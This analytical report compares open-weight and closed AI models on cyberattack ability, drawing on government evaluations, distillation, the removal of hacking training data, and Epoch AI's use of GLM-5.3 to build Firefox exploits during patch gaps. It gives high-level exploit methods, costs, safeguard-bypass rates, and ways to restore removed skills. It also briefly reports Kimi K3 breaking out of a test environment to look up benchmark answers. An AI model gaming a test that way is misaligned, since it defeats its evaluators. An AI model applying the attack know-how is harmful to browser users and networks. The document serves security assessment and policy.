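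In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher and author Raschka measured general ability rather than hacking. Raschka used an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights came out to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

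| Open-weight model | Lag on the day of release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The lag does not shrink steadily in these figures. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was closer to the closed models of 2024 than Kimi K3 was to those of 2026. DeepSeek-R1's lag agrees with *How far behind are open models?*, which puts R1 4.3 months behind OpenAI's o1-preview.

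Raschka also gives the lag as of 3 December. By then, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag behind Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched, had grown from 64 days to 93, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Counted to the present day, the lag is the age of the best ability anyone can download, and it rises by a day every day until the next release. Defenders planning ahead need the lag at release, which is how long open developers took to catch up, because they can use it to estimate roughly when an open-weight model will next match a closed one.

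### Why the figures differ

The next table puts the estimates side by side. The one marked "recounted" uses Epoch AI's scores and the end-of-August release.

| Source | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4.3 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber range | almost 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All subjects | 6 months |
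| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Barry, recounted | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 4–5 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 2.1 months |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General index | 5.8 months |

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind on hacking but six months behind overall, where it matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The difference was similar for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI put five months behind on short hacking tasks. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a general lag of about eight months. Even two hacking tests can rank the same models differently. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench to GPT-5.5's 40.7%, but 65.6% on a collection of capture-the-flag puzzles to GPT-5.5's 70.5%.

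Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Developers can train models to do well on a public test, or its questions can end up in training data by accident. CAISI's results fit this explanation. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding as better than Opus 4.7's, but on CAISI's unpublished software test the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. AISI's tasks are less exposed to this problem than the public benchmarks in Epoch AI's index.

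A poor set-up makes an open-weight model look further behind than it is. Evaluators often rent such models from outside providers, some of which run them badly. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores. Even so, the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had recommended.

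The measured lag also depends on which closed models the comparison includes. Raschka includes only those the public can use, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview in April, so the lag measures their head start if it includes that model and ordinary customers' head start if it doesn't.

An error of two or three points on Epoch AI's cyber index shifts the estimated lag by about a month, because the best closed models rose by 14 points between March and September, or 2.3 points a month. The rise wasn't steady. More than half of it came in one step with Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI estimated was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

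Estimates of how far open-weight models trail Mythos depend on the measure. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post from Anthropic, count GLM-5.3 as having similar exploit-building skill, which would put the lag at a little under five months. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos, so by that measure the lag had already passed six months and hadn't ended. The index is the stricter comparison, but an attacker doesn't need a model that fully matches Mythos. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could already build working exploits for Firefox.

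A lag of four to seven months is still a reasonable estimate for the best open-weight model at its release, with about four months for short tasks and about seven for long attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the gap has "broadly held" since July.

### Catch-up time and shrinking time

All these figures stop at the first open-weight model that equals a closed one. That model may be too large for most people to run themselves. The full delay before an ability becomes cheap and widespread has two parts:

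- Catch-up time runs from the release of a closed model to the release of the first open-weight model that equals it.
- Shrinking time runs from that open-weight model to a small one that can do the same work on a single workstation.

Distilling closed models can shorten the time open-weight models take to catch up, because it gives the open developer worked examples of skills its own model lacks. A distillation cascade among open-weight models shortens the time it takes to reproduce a large model's skills in smaller ones. Once the large model is out, any number of groups can collect its agent records and train small students on them at the same time.

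The best published clue to shrinking time, the delay before small models match large open-weight ones, concerns general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI models within a year. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the best models in general ability by about three months on average. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a shrinking time of up to nine months, but this is rough because the two studies used different models and methods.

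Shrinking time also depends on the level of ability needed. For competition mathematics at the level of o1-mini, it was zero, because DeepSeek released its 32-billion-parameter student on the same day as R1. For mathematics at R1's level, it was longer, because none of the six students equalled their teacher. Hacking may follow the same pattern. The small students in Amazon's two puzzle projects beat DeepSeek-V3 overall but solved fewer of the hardest puzzles, so easy skills probably reach small models well before difficult ones.

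The two parts can overlap. Someone can distil a closed model into a small student without waiting for a large open-weight model to match it, as Lbath and colleagues did when they trained a 31-billion-parameter model on GPT-5.4-mini's repairs. This works only as long as the closed model's owner either doesn't notice or allows it.

These dates are invented to show how the parts add up. A closed model comes out on 1 February 2027 and scores 60 on a hacking test. The table gives the dates when other models reach 60.

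| Case | Large open-weight model | Catch-up time | Small model | Shrinking time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 1 July | 150 days | 1 November | 123 days | 273 days |
| Developer distils the closed model | 1 June | 120 days | 2 October | 123 days | 243 days |
| The same, followed by an open cascade | 1 June | 120 days | 1 August | 61 days | 181 days |

In this illustration, distilling the closed model saves 30 days and the cascade saves another 62. A lag calculated by AISI's method would be 120 days in each of the last two cases, so it would not reflect the 62-day saving. To measure shrinking time, evaluators would have to run the same hacking tests on small models every few months and record when each one passes an old closed model's score.

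### How much of the lag is due to distillation

None of the published figures isolates the effect of distillation on catch-up time. An open developer might also catch up because it bought more chips, found a better training method or did more reinforcement learning.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven. GLM-5.2 matched only the older Opus 4.6 in AISI's tests, and even if it was distilled, we don't know how well it would have done without training on the other models' outputs.

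GLM-5.3 kept GLM-5.2's base model, and all its gains came from later training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), which relies on Z.ai's announcement. That rules out a larger pretraining run as the cause of the improvement. But the later training could include both reinforcement learning and imitation of another model's solutions. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of collecting such solutions, and Z.ai hasn't published how much each method contributed.

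The most direct evidence would come from training the same base model twice, with equal compute and the same reinforcement learning, and leaving the closed model's text out of one run. The difference in scores would then convert into time:

months saved = (score with the teacher's text − score without it) ÷ points the closed frontier gains per month

Suppose the two versions scored 160 and 157 on Epoch AI's cyber index. At 2.3 points a month, that 3-point gap would mean distillation had saved about 1.3 months. OpenAI's experiment with exact traces and summaries came close to this design, but both of its student models learned from a closed model's text, so it had no version trained without such text.

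Few outsiders could afford such a test on a model of GLM-5.3's size. Developers could provide much of the evidence by publishing data they already have: the share of their training text that came from each outside model, the compute spent on each training stage, and hacking scores after each stage. DeepSeek published scores for R1 after each stage, but none for hacking.

Comparing companies is a poor way to measure the effect of distillation. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 111 days closer to the closed models than Amazon Ergo was. Anthropic accuses Kimi's developer, Moonshot, of copying Claude on a large scale and has made no such accusation against Amazon. Distillation may explain some of the 111 days, but so may differences in the companies' staff, data, methods and aims.

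The defences that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in autumn 2026 may provide better evidence of how much time distillation from closed models saves. If it saves a lot and the defences work, open-weight models trained after the change should take longer to catch up. The effect could take months to appear, because developers can keep training on text they have already collected. To detect it, researchers would need to know when each open developer collected its data and when it released its model.

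## Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro: frontier coding in an open model

Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was close to the best closed models at coding but far behind them at hacking, even though finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as writing the program. K3.1 Pro, also open-weight, followed in October and matched a leading closed model from June on AISI's new cyber ranges, although Moonshot had removed hacking material from the model's training data.

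### K3's coding and hacking scores

K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek-R1, and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. It scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, half a point below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On SWE-Marathon, another software benchmark, it scored 42.0%, seven points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

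UK AISI and CAISI published their joint evaluation of K3's hacking ability on 23 July, a week after the model's release. They used two tests. The first, ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches in turning a flaw into a working attack: crashing the program, reading and writing memory that should be off limits, taking control of what the program does next, and finally running any code on the target, which is called arbitrary code execution. The second test was "The Last Ones", the simulated company network on which AISI had already tested GLM-5.2.

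The table combines the evaluators' figures with the more exact ExploitBench scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% (average) |
| Tasks at the top exploit level, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 (average) |
| Average step reached on the range, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
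| Range completed, out of 10 runs | 1 | – | 6 and 7 (best two models) |

K3's Terminal-Bench score was 99% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but its ExploitBench score was only 42% of the US average. The evaluators didn't name the US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*), so we can't compare coding and hacking scores model by model.

The evaluators disabled the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but ordinary customers get these models with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting anything in the tests. An attacker in July could therefore choose between K3, which was weaker but would help, and stronger models with safeguards on. The table shows only the difference in ability.

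K3 scored zero at the top level, clearly far below the US models, which succeeded on almost half of the 41 tasks. K3 might still be able to write a complete exploit occasionally, since a model with a 7% chance of success on each task would fail all 41 about one time in 20.

The range result is more worrying than the average suggests. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a foothold. If its chance of success is 10% per network, an attacker who tries ten such networks has a 65% chance of compromising at least one. But ten attempts are very little data, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

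Some of the gap came from how quickly closed models had improved. GPT-5.5, a closed model from April, scored 40.7% on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier tests. If the settings were similar, K3 trailed that model, which was three months older, by 8.5 points, much less than it trailed July's leaders.

### Did closed models' filters hold K3 back?

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's uneven abilities. US science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters let customers ask about programming and agent work but block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks. A developer that copied Claude's answers would get many examples of coding and very few of attacking software, so its student model would be good at coding but poor at hacking. The evaluators could see the US models' full hacking ability only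 because the filters were off, and a developer using the public service can't turn them off.

The best evidence that filters can have this effect is Anthropic's report that Z.ai's researchers stopped using Fable for hacking exercises because its safeguards made the results worse. A developer collecting general coding data might never have noticed the problem.

A filter has to block nearly every relevant record to keep a skill out of a large dataset. Suppose a copier collects a million agent records and 1% of the requests ask for an exploit. A filter that blocks 95% of these still lets 500 through, while one that blocks 99.9% lets through only ten. Amazon's CTF-Dojo project used about 500 records to raise its largest student model's score on hacking puzzles by ten points. Real exploits are harder than most of those puzzles, so 500 examples might help less with those.

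OpenAI's experiment with exact traces suggested that models also learn some hacking from permitted text. If K3 learned from similar text, it should have picked up some of the same ability, even if every offensive request was blocked.

The explanation also depends on K3 having learned a lot from Claude, which nobody outside the two companies can confirm. The July campaign that OpenAI attributes to people working for Moonshot peaked a week after K3's release, too late to have contributed much to its training. K3 also lags in mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Filters against hacking don't block mathematics, so something else must explain that gap, and it might explain part of the hacking gap too.

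### Three other explanations

Moonshot may have deliberately left hacking material out of K3, as it did for K3.1 Pro three months later. But *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a close reading of Moonshot's announcement, reports that when the company looked into the newer model's hacking ability, it found security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. This suggests that Moonshot hadn't known its usual training recipe included them, which makes an earlier, deliberate removal less likely.

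K3 may have had too little reinforcement learning on tasks like these. A developer that uses more compute for reinforcement learning, or has more environments for the model to practise in, could become far better than its rivals at exploits even if they match it on ordinary coding.

The tests may also have cut K3 off early, because it had 100 million tokens for each run on the range and a model that reasons at great length uses them up sooner. Token limits greatly affected scores in OpenAI's distillation experiment, but they hardly changed how GLM-5.2 compared with closed models on AISI's short tasks. UK AISI and CAISI also call their results preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements restricted which tests they could run, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

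These explanations predict different results, so researchers could test them:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models' filters | Compare K3 on tasks the filters block and on permitted security tasks of equal difficulty | K3 does much worse on the blocked tasks |
| Deliberate omission | Examine Moonshot's records of what it excluded from training | The records list hacking data |
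| Too little reinforcement learning | Train K3 further without any new text from other models | Its exploit scores rise sharply |
| Token limits | Repeat the tests with several times as many tokens | K3 keeps improving after the US models level off |

For the first test, researchers could pick two sets of tasks, one that a closed model's filters permit and one that they block, on which the model scores the same with its filters off. Suppose it scores 70% on both, while K3 scores 60% on the permitted set and 30% on the blocked one. K3 being weaker overall would not easily explain that 30-point difference. Moonshot could still have caused it by deliberately leaving hacking data out of K3's training, since that would remove roughly what a filter blocks. Only Moonshot's own records could show whether it did.

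The explanations can also be true together. A model with few examples of exploits in its training text will rarely succeed at first, so reinforcement learning will have few successes to reward. Filters could lower a model's score in two ways, by limiting what it imitates and by slowing what it learns through practice.

### K3.1 Pro and more reinforcement learning

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with substantially more post-training (the training that follows pretraining). Most of the work went into reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task at once. Moonshot therefore came close to running the third test in the table, but it hasn't said whether the extra training also used text from other models.

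K3.1 Pro is level with the best closed models at coding. Moonshot AI reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Moonshot's own benchmark of long coding jobs, it scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for K3.

In one long internal test at Moonshot, K3.1 Pro built a simulator of human walking on top of an open-source anatomical model with 402 muscle components. At first the simulated person collapsed within seconds, but after 167 rounds of work it walked for 11.2 seconds. When changing the simulator's rewards failed to fix the arm movements, K3.1 Pro examined the simulator itself and, according to Maier, found and corrected 36 errors in how the program calculated the leverage of shoulder muscles. Finding a security flaw involves much the same work, because the model has to notice that a program behaves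 oddly and search a large amount of code for the reason.

### What removing the cyber data achieved

As Moonshot scaled up post-training, it saw the model get steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws. It traced the improvement to security-related material in the mid-training data and to security tasks among the reinforcement learning environments. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses more carefully chosen text. For the public version, Moonshot removed the security material and tasks but kept the general coding tasks.

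Moonshot then measured the effect on an unpublished test. The model receives a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to achieve arbitrary code execution. The flaws are real and recent, in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, and the software's built-in protections stay on. A task counts as solved if one of three attempts succeeds. The first column of figures in the table comes from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, and the second is calculated from the first.

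| Model | Tasks solved | If the test has 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

All four percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 21, so the test may have only 21 tasks. In that case, the model solved two fewer tasks after the removal, which could be chance. The ten-task gain from K3 to the released K3.1 Pro is much too large to be chance. If the test has 42 or 63 tasks, the evidence that the removal had an effect is somewhat stronger, but the effect is still small compared with the gain from K3 to K3.1 Pro.

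An attacker could probably make up the difference with a few more attempts. If a model has the same independent chance *p* of success on every attempt, it solves a task within three attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)³

The published scores then imply a *p* of 54% for the unfiltered version and 43% for the released one. The released model would therefore need between four and five attempts to do as well as the unfiltered one does in three. In practice, some tasks are much harder than others, and the released model might never solve a few of them.

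The same scores show how much of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability came from training that had nothing obvious to do with security:

share of the rise = (released version − K3) ÷ (unfiltered version − K3) = (81.0 − 33.3) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) = 83%

About five-sixths of the improvement therefore remained after the removal. Some of that may come from security material that Moonshot's filter missed or that K3 had already learned from, but general practice in coding and long tasks probably produced most of the gain. This is evidence against the idea that filters on closed models can keep hacking skills out of models distilled from them. K3 seems to have lacked reinforcement learning more than examples of attacks, and the skill appeared once Moonshot supplied more of that training.

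Moonshot removed the data to meet a fairly low standard. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company doesn't want its open weights to raise the overall limit of hacking ability. Maier reports that Moonshot believes K3.1 Pro meets this standard because it trails closed models that had been public for at least three months. A developer could meet the same standard and still cut the cyber lag to three months, below AISI's estimate of four to seven.

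Moonshot also argues that open weights help defenders, especially those maintaining old software that rarely gets a security review, and that the ability should spread gradually. The first point is reasonable, but the ability will spread gradually only if every open developer shows the same restraint, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash had already scored higher on Moonshot's test.

Moonshot may have had other motives. Constantin recalls that K3 drew scrutiny in August for breaking out of a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A week before the announcement, China had proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malware. Few developers have published scores for the same model with and without security data, so the comparison is useful whatever Moonshot's motives were.

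### AISI's new ranges

In findings dated 8 December 2026, AISI compared how well K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June, could attack whole networks. The tests used three new ranges with better security than "The Last Ones". Both models used the same agent software and had no internet access. AISI ran Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and K3.1 Pro as Moonshot's API served it. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed results.

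| Range | Set-up | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Starts inside a small company network with antivirus on every machine | Completed 3 of 10 runs, average step 20 of 23 | Completed 2 of 10 runs, average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Starts outside with no passwords, and the machines are patched | Completed 1 of 10 runs | Completed none, best run reached step 21 of 23 |
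| Zero Energy | No planted route in and no known weakness | Completed none of 12 runs | Completed none of 12 runs |

There were too few runs for K3.1 Pro's small leads to be meaningful, and AISI says only that the two models perform comparably. Both could work around antivirus software, which was absent from AISI's earlier ranges. Neither could build a complete attack on Zero Energy, the hardest range, where reviewers had checked that there was no known way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved it in every run they completed.

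That last result shows why hacking ability shouldn't be judged from coding scores. K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra by 7.5 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, yet it failed 12 times on a network that Astra models got into consistently. Similarly, K3 was half a point below the best score on one coding benchmark but reached less than half the best score on exploits. Better coding does seem to lead to better hacking, but a model can reach the frontier in coding months before it does in hacking.

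K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. AISI didn't have to modify the model or trick it into helping, so a user with no skill in removing safeguards would have got the same help. Moonshot had reduced what the model could do but hadn't trained it to decline such work, so almost nothing stopped people from using it for network attacks.

Each attempt was limited to 200 million tokens, and each successful run cost about $42 at API prices. If failed runs cost the same, the ten attempts on Doing Life cost $420, or $140 per completed attack, and the single success on Doing Life Advanced cost $420 including the failed attempts. Failed runs may cost more because they can continue until they reach the token limit. Even at several times these prices, the attack would be cheap compared with the days of expert work it replaces.

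K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights were published closer to five months after. In July, UK AISI had left open whether open-weight models would repeat the spring's large jumps in hacking ability. K3.1 Pro has now repeated at least some of them, and the lag has stayed within the earlier range. Defenders get about as much warning as before, but the hacking ability that then becomes public is much greater. AISI expects open-weight models to match December's best closed models during 2027.

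Like AISI's earlier ranges, these had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Two of the three had a planted route to the goal, and none included cloud services. AISI didn't test exploit development, so its results can't be used to check Moonshot's 81.0%. It also had no unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro for comparison, so it's unknown whether removing the security data affected how well the model attacks networks. The effect may have been small, because moving through a company network takes a lot of ordinary system administration, and Moonshot had no reason to remove data about that.

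### Can users teach the removed skills back?

Refusal training is easy to undo because it leaves the underlying skill in the model. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) examines the more ambitious approach of deleting a skill after an evaluation has flagged it. A useful method would have to work on a finished model, survive later fine-tuning and leave neighbouring skills intact. The researchers tried a range of methods on harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills, including recalling facts and executing code, and none met all three conditions. They also point out that no change to the weights can make recovery impossible, since someone with enough compute could train a new model from scratch, so the realistic aim is to make recovery require substantial resources.

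Leaving the material out of pretraining does this better. In the best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch without documents about dangerous biology. They used a list of keywords to flag suspect documents. Their stricter filter removed everything flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents, while the milder one used a small language model to recheck part of the data and restore harmless documents. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects and resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material over 10,000 steps. People can usually undo safeguards added after training within several hundred steps.

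Other studies agree that filtering lasts longer than later deletion:

- *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical text from the training of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest, undoing the strictest filter took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing a leading deletion method. Larger models needed less text to recover, relative to the size of their pretraining.
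- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also trained the model at intervals to make such text less probable. A model with a billion parameters then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone.
- *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that biology developers already use the method. The makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

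The meaning of this resistance is disputed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) took the unfiltered model from the *Deep Ignorance* experiment and rearranged some of its internal numbers without changing its answers. The rearranged model then relearned the biology more slowly than the filtered one, although it had never lost the knowledge. So slow relearning can depend on how a model's internal numbers are arranged, as well as on what the model knows. The result applies to particular training runs and a particular budget. It doesn't overturn the finding that filtering helps, but a developer can't treat a filter as a guarantee without testing it against several kinds of retraining.

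Moonshot's removal of security data is probably weaker than any of these filters. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, and Moonshot describes removing the data from mid-training and reinforcement learning, so the model presumably retains whatever K3 learned about security in pretraining. Hacking is also harder to filter than biology. A model can't easily work out the facts about a particular virus if they were left out of its training data, but most of what it needs to write an exploit is general knowledge of memory, operating systems and debugging. Moonshot had to keep that knowledge because the model couldn't code without it.

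O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could use the missing information when they were given it, for example through a search tool, and that none of their defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. An agent looking for flaws normally has the source code and can often read manuals and published reports of similar flaws, so gaps in what it remembers matter less than they would in a closed-book exam.

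Nobody has published an attempt to restore K3.1 Pro's missing skills, so how much work it would take is a guess. The amount of text wouldn't be a problem. At the average record length in one OpenThoughts-Agent dataset, 300 million tokens is about 20,000 agent records, a fifth of what that project used for its final model. The size of K3.1 Pro is a bigger obstacle. At one byte per parameter, its weights alone would fill about 35 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and training needs much more memory. This would stop most individuals, but not a company or a government. Few attackers would have much reason to try, though, since the released model already solves 81.0% of Moonshot's tasks.

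### Choosing a different open teacher

Models trained on a filtered model's output inherit its gaps. If a university group has K3.1 Pro write agent records for ordinary software tasks and trains a small model on them, the student will see fewer examples of exploits than it would with an unfiltered teacher. For groups with no interest in hacking, Moonshot's filtering could lower the hacking ability of a whole branch of a distillation cascade without disadvantaging them. An API filter on a closed model affects its students in the same way, but the developer can change it later, which isn't possible with published weights.

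Anyone who wants hacking skills can choose another teacher. On Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash beat the released K3.1 Pro by almost five points. A group could collect exploit records from the DeepSeek model and coding records from K3.1 Pro, then train one student on both. Moonshot's filter wouldn't affect the exploit records, and its licence couldn't govern them.

The hacking ability available to the public therefore depends on the least careful of the strong open developers. Suppose five companies publish models of similar strength, and each independently has an 80% chance of removing its security data. The chance that all five do so is 33%, and a single model that keeps the data can serve as a teacher for everyone else. Restraint by one company still delays public access somewhat if its model would have been the strongest available, since a comparable model may be weeks or months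 away.

Any delay gained in autumn 2026 would have been short, because Z.ai had already announced GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model had the best CyberGym score of any model in the company's tests. It has 753 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as K3.1 Pro, which means that far more groups have the hardware to run it as a teacher.

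## GLM-5.3 and unshipped Firefox fixes

Barry estimates that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models at hacking by six to seven months. But in autumn 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used it to build working attacks on six successive versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. An open-weight model that trails the frontier can still do serious damage if the attack needs less skill than frontier models have.

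### The patch gap

Firefox is open-source, and when its developer, Mozilla, fixes a security flaw, the corrected code is public before the new version reaches users. Security researchers call the time in between the patch gap. During this gap, an attacker can study the fix, work out what was wrong and attack users, who have no update to install yet.

An attacker has to pick out the security fixes from all the other changes and build an attack before the update ships. Mozilla makes the fixes harder to spot by describing them as ordinary improvements, Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, a German news report on the study. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) write in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that few attackers could do this in the past, because it took either a lot of time and expertise or special access to closed models with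 advanced hacking ability.

AI has also given attackers more fixes to study. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in October. When defenders fix a flaw in public code, attackers may be able to use the fix to find and exploit the flaw before users receive the update.

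### How Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3

Epoch AI set out to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each Firefox version, GLM-5.3 worked offline with the browser, a few simple tools and whatever information was public on the day that version came out. Epoch AI instructed it at the start to look for fixes that were not yet in the stable release, and it had no human help after that. The model identified the security fixes and selected which flaws to use.

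An attack succeeded if it produced a web page that took a file from the computer of anyone who opened the page in Firefox. The visitor didn't have to click on or download anything. A real attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October (156.0 to 158.0.1). Each attempt could last up to 48 hours, and the fastest success took about 12 hours. During its attempts, the model diagnosed crashes and abandoned approaches that failed.

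To access the file in the most recent versions, the model needed an undisclosed flaw as well as one taken from a published fix, because Firefox's other protections still blocked access. Cornelißen reports that the model found the undisclosed flaw by itself in every attempt. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October.

This makes the result more impressive in one way, since the model did more than read other people's fixes. But the six successes are not independent evidence, because several relied on the same hidden flaw. With that flaw gone, the researchers expect similar attacks on Firefox 159.0 to be substantially harder, and they may not work at all.

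### What the attacks cost

The table gives Epoch AI's approximate spending at API prices. The second row is simply six times the first.

| Work | Cost |
|---|---|
| Attacking one Firefox version | $1,000 |
| Attacking all six versions | $6,000 |
| All the Firefox research | more than $100,000 |
| Attempts on Chrome, all unsuccessful | $100,000 |

The six attacks account for at most 6% of the Firefox spending. The rest went to preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker starting from nothing would have to repeat some of that work, but probably not all, since real attackers don't need to hide later information from the model. The first attack would therefore cost between $1,000 and $100,000, and later ones would cost close to $1,000.

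Even a price of $100,000 might not deter a criminal group, because Firefox has about 200 million users. If 10,000 of them opened the page before updating, a $1,000 attack would cost 10 cents per victim and a $100,000 attack would cost $10.

The failure on Chrome shows that the method doesn't work on every browser. Ament and colleagues don't treat the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They name Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet public, as one possibility. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

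No provider's safeguards interrupted the work, including those on Z.ai's own service. The researchers presented the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as an attacker would. In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic had found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so Epoch AI's separate experiment is useful corroboration.

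Closed models could already do a harder version of this work. Anthropic had shown that Mythos could work backwards from Windows fixes, even though Windows' source code is private and the model had to turn the finished program back into readable code. Epoch AI hasn't tested open-weight models on that task, but expects the threat to grow as they improve.

### When a lag stops giving protection

An attack becomes possible with open-weight models as soon as

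skill of the best open-weight model ≥ skill the attack needs

This condition doesn't depend on the skill of the best closed model, so GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox 158 whether the best closed models were slightly ahead of it or years ahead. A lag of six months delays the attack by six months and gives no protection after that.

The distance from the frontier matters more when attackers and defenders are searching the same program for unknown flaws. If defenders have already used a stronger model to find and fix everything GLM-5.3 could find, an attacker using GLM-5.3 will find little. A stronger model doesn't give the same protection in the patch gap. It may even make matters worse for a while, because each flaw it helps defenders fix gives a weaker model another fix to study.

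Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* describes the underlying change as AI altering the gap between skill and ability faster than earlier technology did. An attacker who can't read Firefox's code can now get a result that used to require someone who could.

Defenders can still make attacks require more skill, as Mozilla did by removing the hidden flaw. They can also give attackers less time. The six Firefox versions covered 40 days, so each was current for about 6.7 days on average. An attacker who starts on release day and needs 12 to 48 hours would have a working attack for about five or six days before the next version appears, and longer against anyone slow to update.

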